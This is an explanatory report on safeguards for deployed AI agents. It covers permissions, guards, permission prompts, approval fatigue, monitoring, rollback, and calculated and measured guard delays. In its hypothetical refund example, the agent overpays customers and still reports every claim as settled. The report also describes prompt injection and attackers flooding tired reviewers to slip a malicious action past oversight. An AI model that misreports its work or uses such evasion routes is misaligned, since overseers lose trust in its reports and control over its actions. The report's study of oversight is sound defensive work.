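# Safeguarding deployed AI agents: delays from checks, human oversight and recovery from errors

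## What a deployed agent does and where its safeguards act

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. Businesses and individuals use agents to write and run software, browse websites, answer customers and update records. Agents can do harm directly because they act on other systems, as *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out, whereas a chatbot mostly does harm when a person acts on what it wrote. The people who deploy agents therefore add safeguards, but automated checks take time, people who supervise many steps stop looking closely at them, and some actions, such as payments, are hard or impossible to undo.

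### The agent loop

In a hypothetical example, an online shop that sells household goods uses an agent to settle refund claims. One morning five claims are waiting, and the support manager gives the agent a single instruction to settle them according to the returns policy.

The model only produces text. The software around it, the harness, builds the model's input, carries out the actions the model specifies, keeps state and applies checks. The harness first sends the model the manager's instruction and a list of available tools. The model returns either a closing message or a tool call, which specifies one action for the harness to carry out, such as looking up an order. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the input and sends it all back to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The cycle repeats until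 the model returns a message without a tool call, and an agent may make hundreds of calls first.

The refund agent makes forty, eight for each claim:

| Call within a claim | Action | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the customer's message | Nothing |
| 2 | Look up the order | Nothing |
| 3 | Look up the payment | Nothing |
| 4 | Look up the carrier's delivery record | Nothing |
| 5 | Read the returns policy for the product | Nothing |
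| 6 | Write the decision into the order database | A record on the shop's own system |
| 7 | Send the refund through the payment provider | Money leaves the shop's account |
| 8 | Email the customer | A message reaches the customer's inbox |

These forty calls and their results make up one run, the whole sequence of an agent's actions and observations on one task. A run is called a trajectory in many papers.

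Suppose the customer in the third claim reports one broken lamp, worth €45, from an order of €180. The policy allows a refund of the whole order only if everything in it arrives damaged. At call 21 the agent reads that policy, and the model wrongly concludes that any damage qualifies for a full refund. At call 23 the harness sends the customer €180. The mistaken conclusion stays in the model's input, and the agent applies it again in the fourth and fifth claims, where each customer also reports a single damaged item. By call 40 the shop has three wrong records, three overpayments and three emails that confirm the wrong amounts. The agent still lists all five claims as settled in its closing message.

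In this simple form of the loop, each call waits for the result of the one before, so a check that delays one call delays every call after it. The model can act on the database or the payment provider only through the harness, which makes the harness the natural place for a check. However, Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, an isolated area with restricted access to files and the network, covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself provides. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. If the shop connects the payment provider's tool in this way, restrictions on the agent's command line won't stop a refund.

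There is no generally accepted definition of an agent. Staufer and colleagues limited their catalogue of widely used products to systems that work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of their own, have write access to a computer, and can handle instructions that leave details open. The refund agent clearly meets the tool-call and write-access requirements. It might not meet the last one, and the catalogue also excludes agents built for a single domain. The safeguards below still apply to it, because they depend on what an agent can change and hardly at all on how many kinds of task it can handle.

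### Where a safeguard can act

**Permissions set beforehand.** Before the run starts, the shop decides what the agent may do. It might allow the agent to read orders and payments, write only to the refund fields of the database, and send refunds of up to €200. Software can enforce these limits the same way every time. A sentence in the agent's instructions ("refund only damaged items") is much weaker, because it works only if the model follows it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) draw this distinction in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and also explain why fixed limits are not enough. New sub-goals come up during a task, so a user cannot list every necessary permission in advance, and whether an action is acceptable often depends on its meaning in context. The €200 cap would not stop the mistaken €180 refund. A €50 cap would, but it would also block a legitimate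 €120 refund for a chair.

A **guard** is an automated check that runs before each action and allows, blocks or escalates it, using either fixed rules or a model. At call 23, a rule could compare the refund with the price of the items in the claim, while a second model could check whether €180 fits the customer's message and the policy. The two types of guard differ in speed and in what they can catch.

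When a harness combines guards with permissions, their order matters. In the automatic mode of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, permission rules apply before a classifier, which automatically judges proposed actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes an exception in which the harness sets aside any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because commands under such a rule would bypass the classifier.

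A guard's miss rate is the share of unacceptable actions it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions it stops. Suppose the refund agent proposes 2,000 refunds, of which 40 are wrong. A guard that lets 10 of those 40 through has a miss rate of 25%. If it also stops 98 of the 1,960 correct refunds, its false-block rate is 5%. Judging a guard requires both rates, because a guard that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero and a false-block rate of 100%. The same two rates apply to a person who reviews the agent's actions.

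A guard can also be unavailable, because its server is down or its answer comes too late. A harness that fails open then lets actions proceed, while one that fails closed blocks them. If the guard is down at call 23, failing open sends out the €180 unchecked. Failing closed keeps the money in the account but leaves every remaining claim waiting, including any the agent would have settled correctly. The shop could fail open on lookups and closed on payments.

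A **permission prompt** is a request that a person approve one action before the harness carries it out. It is used when a guard escalates the action or the shop's rules require approval. The support manager may know things that are not in the agent's input, for instance that a colleague promised this customer a full refund by telephone. But she also needs the right information from the prompt. If it shows "refund €180" without the customer's message, she cannot tell that €45 was the correct amount.

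The manager also has to keep reading the permission prompts, and approval fatigue is the decline in a person's scrutiny as those prompts accumulate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this among its own users, who stop paying close attention after clicking "approve" many times. Many harnesses offer an "always allow" button to reduce the number of prompts. Wang and colleagues object that each click on it widens the agent's permissions and nothing later narrows them. If the manager clicks it after two correct refunds, the €180 goes out without a prompt.

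Wang and colleagues argue that a model cannot take over the person's part, at least with present models. A user's request seldom contains everything the user wants, so a judging model would lack some of the information it needs. An attacker who hides instructions in text that the agent reads, known as prompt injection, may also be able to mislead the judging model in the same way. By contrast, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents a mode in which the system makes permission decisions for the user, and the company has since made it the default on several of its plans. Anthropic compares its classifier with what users do when they click through prompts. Wang and colleagues accept that prompts work badly today, but argue from what only the user can know. Evidence about how carefully people read prompts therefore matters much more to Anthropic's argument than to theirs.

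**Monitoring during the run.** A human or automated monitor follows the run and can interrupt it, but the agent does not wait for its approval at each step. In the refund run, a monitor might notice at call 31 that the agent has refunded two whole orders when only one item in each was damaged. Stopping the run there prevents the third overpayment, but the first two have already gone out.

Monitoring also changes the person's job. Staufer and colleagues use a scale from earlier research that describes an agent's autonomy by its user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The support manager is an approver when she answers permission prompts. Under monitoring she becomes an observer, so she is interrupted less often but must decide for herself when to step in.

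**Review of the finished work.** After call 40, a person or another model can check the result. The database entries and payments are better to check than the closing message, because they are the refund agent's main output. Bolin notes that a coding agent's main output is, similarly, often the code it has changed on the user's machine. A reviewer who compares the entries and payments with the five claims will find the overpayments. A reviewer who also has the record of the run can trace all three overpayments to the misreading at call 21, which a prompt about a single payment would probably not reveal.

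**Rollback or compensation afterwards.** A checkpoint is a saved copy of state, and rollback restores that copy after an error. If the harness saved the order database before the third claim, rollback removes the three wrong records. It cannot undo the payments and emails, which are released effects because they have left the system that the shop controls. The shop can only respond to these with compensation, a new action that offsets a released effect. A shop that has charged a customer wrongly can refund the charge. Here it has paid too much, so it must ask the lamp's buyer to return €135, and she may refuse. A corrected email can explain the mistake, but the first email stays in her inbox.

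The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the amending regulation on EUR-Lex. The Commission's *Scope and objectives* gives recruitment and creditworthiness assessments as examples of high-risk use. It does not mention refund handling among its examples, so the requirement probably would not cover the shop's agent.

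### How delay, attention and recovery trade against each other

The shop could require the manager to approve all forty calls. She would then read 25 prompts about lookups that change nothing, and the five payments would be scattered among 35 other requests. She could limit prompts to the fifteen calls that change something, to the ten that release an effect, or to the five payments. Each shorter list takes less of her attention but lets more actions through unread. If only payments need approval, the agent can make a wrong database entry without her seeing it, which may be acceptable because the entry can be rolled back.

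Prompts take time as well as attention. If the manager is at lunch when the first payment comes up, at call 7, the agent waits until she returns. One reason Anthropic gives for its automatic mode is that a user who must keep approving actions cannot start a large task and walk away.

Dropping every check before the action removes that delay but leaves all errors to be caught at the end, when the review finds three overpayments to recover. A correct stop at call 23 would have left none, provided that someone also corrected the misreading, and a stop just after that call would have left one. Late checks delay the run less but leave more to repair, especially when an early error repeats.

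An automated guard spares the manager most prompts but delays every call it examines. If the shop tunes it strictly and has it escalate doubtful refunds, its false alarms become new prompts for the manager. The shop will have more mistakes to undo if it tunes the guard loosely. Tight permissions need no decision when the agent acts, but someone has to maintain them. Anthropic makes the same point about sandboxes, which are safe but need new configuration for each new capability.

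The shop can ease the conflict by holding all five refunds and emails until the end of the run, when the manager can review them all at once. Nothing irreversible happens before her review. However, customers wait longer for their money, and this approach would not work for an agent whose next step depends on a completed payment.

How much any of these arrangements costs or saves is an empirical matter, and researchers have studied it in several ways. Each kind of evidence answers one question best:

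| Kind of evidence | The question it answers best |
|---|---|
| Calculation | How much delay and how many false alarms follow from given speeds and error rates? |
| Timing measurements | How long does a particular guard hold up a tool call? |
| Simulated and replayed tests | Does a safeguard stop harmful actions and still let the agent finish its work? |
| Experiments with people | Do people who approve or review actions notice the bad ones? |
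| Recorded runs | At which step do errors begin, and how often does the agent correct them? |
| Experiments on undoing and repair | How much of the damage can rollback or a repair remove? |
| Usage data | How much do people approve, interrupt and delegate in ordinary use? |
| Interviews and surveys | Why do practitioners supervise agents in the way they do? |
| Incident reports | What has gone wrong in real deployments, and how long did detection and repair take? |

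## What can be calculated about delay, false alarms and human attention

Calculations of delay and false alarms are only as accurate as the speeds and error rates they use, some of which are hard to know in advance.

### Delay from automated checks

If each step of an agent's run, the model's turn and the tool call together, lasts 4 seconds, a 40-step run takes 160 seconds without checks. If the harness checks every action and waits for the verdict, a check of g seconds adds n × g seconds to a run of n steps. A 0.6-second check therefore adds 24 seconds to the 40-step run, or 15%. These speeds are realistic. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) reports 3.75 seconds per step for the agent, 1.57 seconds for the guard it presents and 0.15 seconds for a smaller classifier.

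The relative delay from a check depends on how slow the agent is. In *SARC*, a proposed design for enforcing rules on agents while they run, Besanson (2026) puts a strong model's turn at tens of seconds. A 0.6-second check adds only 2% to a 30-second step. Besanson still advises against checks that call a second language model, partly on the grounds that they double the time per step. They would do so only if the guard were as slow as the agent, and the SAFETY SENTRY guard needed 42% of the agent's time. Besanson's other objection, that such a check is as unpredictable as the behaviour it should limit, holds regardless of the guard's speed.

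A harness can save time by running a fast filter on every action and a slow check only on the actions the filter flags. If a task has n steps, the filter takes f seconds, the slow check takes c seconds, and the filter flags a share s of the steps, the added time is n × (f + s × c). For a 40-step task, a 0.05-second filter on every step takes 2 seconds and a 1.5-second check on a tenth of the steps takes 6, for a total of 8 seconds. Running the slow check on every step would take 60 seconds. A tenth is a plausible share, since the first stage of Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code flags 8.5% of harmless calls. If the filter flags more than about 37% of steps, the two stages take longer than a single 0.6-second check on every step.

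This saving comes with more missed harm. The harness blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so the slow check can remove false blocks but cannot catch harmful actions that the filter let through. If the filter misses 5% of harmful actions and the slow check misses 10% of those that reach it, the pair misses 14.5% (1 − 0.95 × 0.90). This is a reason to make the filter over-cautious, as Anthropic does.

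A check can also run in parallel with the agent's work. It then adds delay only if it takes longer than that work, so a 0.6-second check alongside a 4-second step adds none. However, the action may take effect before the check finishes. *SPECMEM* (2026), which covers running tool calls before their verification has finished, rules this out for calls that could commit an unrecoverable effect visible outside the system. A call that is safe to repeat can still cause a loss. For example, deleting a file twice has the same result as deleting it once, but the file is still lost if the deletion was a mistake.

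In the refund run, the 25 lookups and five database writes could proceed while their checks run, since rollback can undo the writes. The five payments and five emails would have to wait for their verdicts, adding 6 seconds of delay instead of 24. For checks that run as the agent starts, OpenAI's developer guidance on guardrails similarly recommends parallel checks where speed matters more than wasted work, and blocking checks where starting the agent is too costly or risky.

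*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes a guard that monitors a copy of the run as it happens and holds up only the agent's final reply, so the only delay is a single check at the end. That may be enough for an agent that mainly answers questions, but the refund agent would already have paid out the money before its final message was held for the check.

| Arrangement, for 40 steps of 4 seconds | Added time |
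|---|---|
| 1.5-second check before every action | 60 s |
| 0.6-second check before every action | 24 s |
| 0.05-second filter on every action, 1.5-second check on a tenth | 8 s |
| 0.6-second check before the ten payments and emails, in parallel elsewhere | 6 s |
| One 0.6-second check before the final reply | 0.6 s |

### False blocks over a long run

A low false-block rate per call can still affect most long runs. If the rate is q and the errors are independent, a run with n acceptable calls has no false blocks with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. At 0.4%, the rate Anthropic reports for its full classifier, the chance of at least one false block in 200 acceptable calls is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%, and the average is 0.8 per run. Only calls that the guard examines count towards n. If it examines just the 15 calls in the refund run that change something, the chance falls to about 6%.

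False blocks are probably not independent, though. An agent working on an unusual project may propose similar commands all day, and a guard that misjudges one of them will probably misjudge the others. This correlation leaves the average at 0.8 false blocks per run but concentrates them in fewer runs. Suppose that every false block falls in one run out of ten, where the rate is 4% per call. Nearly all of those runs then have at least one false block, with an average of eight, and the other runs have none, so about 10% of runs are affected instead of 55%.

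Gusto, an Anthropic customer, reports that the classifier blocks at least one call in about 10% of its sessions. This does not show that the classifier's errors are correlated, because the figure includes correct blocks, and independent errors at a rate of 0.4% per checked call would be enough to produce it in sessions with about 26 checked calls.

How much a false block disrupts a run depends on what the harness does next. If it halts the run until someone returns, a 55% chance of a false block makes long unattended work impractical. In Claude Code, the agent instead receives the reason for the block and tries another approach, so a false block usually leads to just one retry. A person has to step in after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If errors were independent, three false blocks in a row would occur in roughly one of 80,000 runs of 200 calls. But a retry tends to resemble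 the action before it. If each retry after a false block has a 50% chance of being falsely blocked too, a quarter of initial false blocks will lead to a request to a person.

False alarms also outnumber true alarms when harm is rare. The guard in the earlier example stopped 30 wrong refunds and 98 correct ones, so about three in four of its alarms were false. If only 2 of the 2,000 refunds had been wrong, the same error rates would have produced about 100 false alarms and one or two true ones.

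### When asking a person pays

Let p be the chance that a proposed action is harmful, L the loss if it goes ahead, r the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches, and c the cost of the interruption. Without a prompt, the expected loss is p × L. With one, it is p × L × (1 − r), plus c. Asking therefore pays if

p × L × r > c.

Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful, that the damage takes 50 hours (180,000 seconds) to repair, and that a review takes 30 seconds. Without review, the expected repair time is 180 seconds per action. A perfect reviewer would save all 180 seconds. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions, the rate that Anthropic measured among paid testers, would save about 24 seconds, which is less than the review takes. Reviewing every action saves time overall only if the reviewer catches more than one in six harmful actions.

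The time c spent on each prompt should also include the time lost when the reviewer rejects acceptable actions. If the reviewer rejects 2% of acceptable actions and each rejection wastes ten minutes, this adds an average of 12 seconds per prompt and raises the break-even catch rate from 17% to 23%.

The answer depends heavily on p and L, which operators can usually only guess. If harm is ten times rarer, even a perfect reviewer saves only 18 seconds per prompt. A guard can help by selecting which actions a person reviews. Suppose the guard from the refund example, with a miss rate of 25% and a false-block rate of 5%, sends the reviewer only the actions it flags. A flagged action then has a 1.5% chance of being harmful instead of 0.1%, and the reviewer with the 13.6% catch rate saves about 360 seconds per prompt. Asking is then clearly worthwhile, unless the many false alarms lead the reviewer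 to approve actions without reading them.

Researchers have tested similar rules for deciding when an agent should ask the user for missing information. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had agents weigh the expected benefit of a question against the effort it demands of the user. This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in four kinds of task, including flight booking and medical diagnosis. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) found that, under the same limit on interruptions, agents using an adapted rule of this type chose less valuable questions than agents that simply had a budget. The adapted rule relied on estimates of how far an answer would reduce uncertainty about the user's meaning, but these estimates did not correlate with the value that the study's judge gave the questions.

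Interruptions also cause longer delays when several agents share one reviewer. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) splits the cost of an escalation into a fixed cost for the review and a congestion cost that grows with the queue. Besanson uses a standard queueing formula to estimate the wait. If a single reviewer can handle μ requests a minute and λ requests a minute arrive at random, the average wait before a review begins is (λ/μ) / (μ − λ) minutes. For example, a reviewer who needs 30 seconds on average can handle two requests a minute. If one request arrives a minute, the average wait is 30 seconds. At 1.8 requests a minute, it is four and a half minutes, so an 80% increase in requests makes the wait nine times as long.

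A cap on daily review time protects the reviewer but, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out, allows the backlog to grow without limit. The expected wait equals the backlog divided by the rate at which reviewers clear it, so if 60 requests are waiting and reviewers clear two a minute, the expected wait is half an hour. *Queue & AI* (2026) concludes from this kind of model that a rational reviewer in a congested queue may check each item less carefully, because time spent on one item delays all the others.

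Better timing can reduce the delay from asking a person for information. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that need information from the same person, with separate penalties for notifying the person, for getting the answer and for each period in which a task remains unfinished. An agent with other work to do can benefit from asking early, because the answer may arrive while it is busy. Which question the person should answer first depends on all the questions waiting, so scoring each agent separately can't give the best order.

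The proposed policy estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other. In 864 synthetic cases, it came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average and reduced costs by 18–31% compared with three common rules for when to ask. However, the model treats every answer as correct (r = 1 in the terms used above). That assumption is much safer for a question about a preferred delivery date than for a permission prompt.

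### Whether an intervention can arrive in time

A monitor that does not hold actions back can prevent harm only if

detection time + reaction time < time until the action becomes irreversible,

with all times counted from the start of the action. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) works out the extreme case. If an action becomes final instantly, adding monitors or lowering their alarm thresholds does not change the probability of harm, and only taking the action out of the agent's reach does. Monitoring starts to help if the action takes some time to become final, and helps more as that time exceeds the average detection delay plus the reaction time. A guard that blocks until it reaches a verdict avoids this race, because the action has not yet begun.

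Few people could stop a fast agent before its next action. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) reports a median gap of 1.53 seconds between actions in five debugging runs. At that pace, if a person took ten seconds to notice a mistake and five more to stop the run, the agent would take about ten more actions in the meantime. Even at 4 seconds a step, the refund agent would send its confirmation email well before the manager could react to the payment.

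Automation speeds up detection more reliably than response. In tests of *AIR* (2026), a system that handles incidents during a run, checks took a small fraction of the agent's running time, but the automated response typically took about as long as the run. That response included restoring the environment, so only halting the agent should be quicker.

Delaying actions, as the shop could do with its refunds and emails, gives more time here too. If the mail server holds each outgoing email for 30 seconds, the manager's 15 seconds are enough.

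The same condition limits what permission prompts can do when an action cannot wait indefinitely. Besanson considers an escalation too slow if the wait for a reviewer exceeds the action's reversibility window, the time within which someone can still undo it without growing costs. In Besanson's example, the harness suspends purchase orders of €50,000 or more for up to ten minutes and denies them if nobody answers. Suppose these orders go to the reviewer described above, and 1.8 arrive each minute. The average time from request to decision would be five minutes, but about one request in seven would take longer than ten and be denied, so legitimate orders would be blocked for lack of reviewers.

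### Simulated reviewers who tire

The rule for when to ask treats the reviewer's catch rate as fixed. If approval fatigue sets in, that rate falls, and each prompt makes later ones less useful. Two simulations explore this possibility, but both assume that fatigue occurs, and neither includes data from human reviewers.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates human review of 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen because they were hard to judge. A guard gives each action a risk score and sends those above a threshold to the reviewer. The reviewer catches every harmful action in the first C reviews, where C is the reviewer's capacity. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, the catch rate is 80% at the 35th review and 20% from the 65th onwards.

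Turan then varied the threshold. When the guard escalates little, it lets harmful actions through itself. When it escalates a lot, the tired reviewer approves them. Protection therefore rises at first and then falls:

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Best share to escalate | Harmful actions let through at that share | Harmful actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
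| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This pattern depends heavily on how steeply the catch rate falls. Once fatigue has begun, each extra escalation lowers the catch rate for every later review by 0.02, until the rate reaches its floor. If 30 harmful actions are still to come, the reviewer will catch 0.6 fewer of them on average. The extra escalation is therefore worthwhile only if the reviewer has more than a 60% chance of catching harm in that one action. If the decline were a tenth as steep, the threshold would be 6%, and escalating nearly everything could be the best policy. If the catch rate did not fall at all, more escalation would never let more harm through, although it would still take up the reviewer's time.

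Turan's result on flooding, in which an attacker buries one malicious action among harmless ones, depends on the same assumption. With a capacity of 25 and a guard that escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. If the guard escalates only 26%, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the chance of approval rises above zero.

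The simulation differs from ordinary use in several ways. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic measured 13.6%, and never recovers after a break. Turan labels two-thirds of the actions as harmful. Turan acknowledges that the fatigue curve is not fitted to data from people and claims only that the shape of the result holds. Even that shape is uncertain because it depends heavily on the assumed decline.

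Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, tested that dependence by simulating sessions of ten tasks in which each prompt makes the reviewer more likely to approve the next one. In their central setting, attacks succeeded 62% of the time when the harness requested approval for nothing, 35% when it requested approval for everything, and 31% when it requested approval only for amounts and new payees. The ranking of the policies changed with other fatigue settings. Turan had varied the reviewer's capacity but kept the rate of decline fixed, which may be why escalating everything did worse in all three cases.

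Asking selectively has a small advantage, but it also changes where the attacks get through. Of the 31%, 25 percentage points came from actions that the harness allowed without a prompt, and only 6 from prompts that the simulated reviewer approved. Most of the remaining risk under that policy therefore came from the choice of which actions to ask about, and a more attentive reviewer could not have reduced that part.

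## Timing measurements of automated checks

Measured guard delays range from practically nothing to more than 20 seconds per task, depending mainly on how much text a language model has to write before the harness gets a verdict.

### Why guards differ in speed

A fixed rule matches strings or recorded states and needs no language model. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for six guards for simulated household robots. AgentSpec, which uses only rules, took 0.00 seconds per episode (one attempt at a task).

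A guard based on a language model takes time to process its input and to generate its answer. The input typically includes the user's request, the run so far and the proposed action, and the model can process all of it in parallel. The model then generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes another pass through the model. A classifier that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" needs a few such passes, whereas a guard that also generates a justification may need hundreds.

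The guard timings from *SAFETY SENTRY* in the previous section show how much time generating text adds to a check, because both guards ran on the same graphics processor (GPU), an NVIDIA A40. Llama Guard 3 8B, the 0.15-second classifier from Meta, generated 3 tokens on average. The paper's own guard generated 78, which contained a decision, a reason and sometimes a question for the user. It took ten times as long, although its underlying model is half the size of Llama Guard. If the extra tokens explain the whole difference, each added about 19 milliseconds.

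Guards that write out their reasoning can also take an unpredictable amount of time. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens that several models wrote while judging tool calls. Their own guard, TS-Guard, averaged about 200 tokens and never wrote more than about 350. Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, averaged 615 and sometimes wrote about 2,000, so its slowest checks would take roughly three times as long as its average ones.

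A guard agent makes several model calls before it reaches a verdict. Mou and colleagues had GPT-4o judge tool calls in two ways. A direct question took 1.98 seconds, while AGrail, a guard agent that works through checklists, took 8.75 seconds with the same model, so the added procedure made the check take 4.4 times as long. The paper describes AGrail as about eight times slower than TS-Guard, but the reported times of 8.75 seconds for AGrail and 1.36 seconds for TS-Guard give a ratio of 6.4.

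The robot tests show the same pattern, although the usual categories can be misleading. RoboGuard and RoboSafe both count as rule-based guards, but both use a language model. RoboGuard uses it to adapt its rules to each scene, which took 7.59 seconds per episode, and RoboSafe uses it to examine every low-level movement, which took 22.81 seconds. MADRA, in which several model-based agents debate each instruction, took 9.72 seconds. Guards that called a single fine-tuned classifier for each check took 0.12 to 0.60 seconds.

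A check's speed also depends on the size of the model, but the total number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) is a poor guide to it. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, compared five models for a guard at Uber that checks users' requests and the agent's replies. A model with 3 billion parameters took a median of 81 milliseconds, and one with 8 billion took 170. Uber chose a model with 30 billion parameters, which took only 95 milliseconds because it uses about 3 billion of them for each token. The smallest model was slightly faster but rejected up to half of the legitimate requests.

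### Measured delays

In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured delay over whole tasks as well as single calls. They used AgentDojo, which tests agents against prompt injection in simulated tasks such as email, banking and travel booking. Their guard took 599.9 milliseconds per call and averaged 4.22 calls per task, which added up to 2.53 seconds, or 7.24% of the total task time.

The table groups the measurements by unit. TS-Bench is a collection of recorded tool calls with safety labels, and SafeAgentBench contains household tasks for simulated robots.

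| Guard | Delay | Unit | Benchmark | Hardware | Timed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's chosen classifier | 0.095 s (median) | Request or reply | Uber's own test queries | Uber's servers | Pal and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.15 s | Step | 50 test cases, 277 steps | One A40 GPU | *SAFETY SENTRY* |
| SAFETY SENTRY guard | 1.57 s | Step | Same 50 test cases | One A40 GPU | *SAFETY SENTRY* |
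| StepGuard | 0.60 s | Tool call | AgentDojo | Not given with the timings | Zheng and colleagues |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 0.90 s | Tool call | AgentDojo | Not given with the timings | Zheng and colleagues |
| TS-Guard | 0.92 s | Tool call | AgentDojo | Not given with the timings | Zheng and colleagues |
| TS-Guard | 1.36 s | Recorded tool call | TS-Bench | Eight H20 GPUs | Mou and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 1.98 s | Recorded tool call | TS-Bench | Provider's servers | Mou and colleagues |
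| AGrail with GPT-4o | 8.75 s | Recorded tool call | TS-Bench | Provider's servers | Mou and colleagues |
| AgentSpec | 0.00 s | Episode | SafeAgentBench, safe tasks | Not given with the timings | Wang and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, EMBGuard | 0.12–0.60 s | Episode | SafeAgentBench, safe tasks | Not given with the timings | Wang and colleagues |
| RoboGuard | 7.59 s | Episode | SafeAgentBench, safe tasks | Not given with the timings | Wang and colleagues |
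| MADRA | 9.72 s | Episode | SafeAgentBench, safe tasks | Not given with the timings | Wang and colleagues |
| RoboSafe | 22.81 s | Episode | SafeAgentBench, safe tasks | Not given with the timings | Wang and colleagues |

Figures from different papers are hard to compare even when the unit is the same. TS-Guard appears twice, and it took 48% longer in one test than in the other, although it generated slightly fewer tokens in the slower test. StepGuard generated two and a half times as many tokens as the SAFETY SENTRY guard in less than half the time. Both are built on models with about 4 billion parameters, so the difference probably comes mostly from the hardware and the serving software.

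Delays per episode differ from delays per call because an episode may contain one check or dozens. MADRA examines the instruction once, whereas RoboSafe examines every movement. If an episode had 15 movements, RoboSafe would need about 1.5 seconds for each, close to the SAFETY SENTRY guard's time per step. Uber's guard runs twice per exchange with a user, however many tool calls the agent makes in between.

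The percentages reported for the two guards are not directly comparable. The 42% given earlier for the SAFETY SENTRY guard is a share of the agent's own time, while StepGuard's 7.24% is a share of the total time, including the guard's. As a share of the total, the 42% becomes 30%. The rest of the gap arises because StepGuard was faster and the agent it guarded was slower. That agent and its tools took about 7.7 seconds per checked call, compared with 3.75 seconds per step for the agent in the SAFETY SENTRY test.

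Whole-task timings can make a guard that often blocks look fast, because a blocked episode ends early. Robots with one version of EMBGuard took 4% less time on safe tasks than robots without a guard.

A fast check can still stop an attack late. AgentSpec checks movements only after planning is complete, so when it stopped an attack, the episode had run for 51–115% of the time an unguarded robot needed for the same task. When Llama Guard checked the instruction text before planning began, it stopped attacks after 2–6% of that time.

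### How to reduce the delay

The SAFETY SENTRY guard takes 1.57 seconds per check, so it would add 63 seconds to the refund agent's 40 calls. Several methods can reduce this delay, but the evidence for them varies.

**Reusing the start of the prompt.** Most of what a guard reads at call 23 is identical to what it read at call 22, including its instructions, the manager's request and the record of earlier calls. A server can store the results of processing this text and resume at the first point where the new input differs. The prompts for StepGuard and TS-Guard list the available tools after the proposed action, which changes at every call, so the server has to process the list again each time. Moving the list to the top would let the server reuse its stored results.

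Caching shortens only the reading phase, so it should help a classifier with a long input more than a guard that writes 200 tokens. Pal and colleagues mention control over caching as one advantage of running the model on Uber's own servers. None of the timings above isolates the effect of caching.

Shortening verdicts is the best-measured way to save time, although the test compared two models rather than one model with and without an explanation. At Llama Guard's speed, checking all 40 calls would take 6 seconds.

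*SAFETY SENTRY* points out that when a check escalates a decision without giving a reason, the person who receives it has to go through the whole situation again. Agents also use explanations. In one of Mou and colleagues' tests, attacks succeeded 26% of the time when the agent received only a safety rating and 7% when it received the full analysis.

The SAFETY SENTRY guard writes some reasoning, then its decision, and then an explanation for the user. A harness could therefore release an approved call as soon as the decision arrives and wait for the explanation only when the guard blocks or escalates the call. The measured time of 1.57 seconds does not include this saving.

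**Staged filters.** If Llama Guard checked all 40 calls and passed four on to the SAFETY SENTRY guard, the checks would take about 12 seconds. But Llama Guard caught only 22% of the unsafe AgentDojo calls in Mou and colleagues' tests, so the pair would miss at least 78% of them.

Pal and colleagues tried a staged guard that compared each message with stored examples and consulted a language model only when there was no close match. They rated it no faster than the language model alone and rejected it because it was harder to maintain.

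Checking only the refund agent's 15 calls that change something would take 24 seconds with the SAFETY SENTRY guard. This figure is a calculation, since Zheng and colleagues had their guards inspect every call. The operator also has to know which calls are harmless, which is not always obvious. For example, a web request that looks like a lookup can send customer data to an outsider in the address.

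If the SAFETY SENTRY guard ran its checks while the agent kept working, and only the ten payments and emails from the earlier calculation had to wait for their verdicts, it would add 16 seconds. Parallel checking remains a proposal for guards on tool calls. Pal and colleagues rule it out for Uber's guard because a request needs approval before the agent starts and a reply needs it before the user sees it. A related experiment has tested a model that runs alongside the agent, but that model detects changes on the screen.

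### When a delay makes an action wrong

Some agents operate a computer by taking a screenshot, working out the next action and then clicking or typing. The screen may change between the screenshot and the action. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, call an action stale if it was valid on the screenshot but a later change on the screen made it invalid. For example, a dialog box may open over the button that the agent is about to click.

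Su and colleagues cite earlier work that found an average gap of 6.51 seconds between screenshot and action on OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks. Other work they cite found that a pop-up during this gap can lower task success by 47%.

Their own system adds a small model that watches the screen while the agent works. The model answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared or the target is still visible. It gives probabilities instead of written text, which makes it fast enough to run continuously. Fixed thresholds then determine what the harness does:

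- If something important changes while the agent is reasoning, the harness cancels the reasoning and starts again from the current screen.
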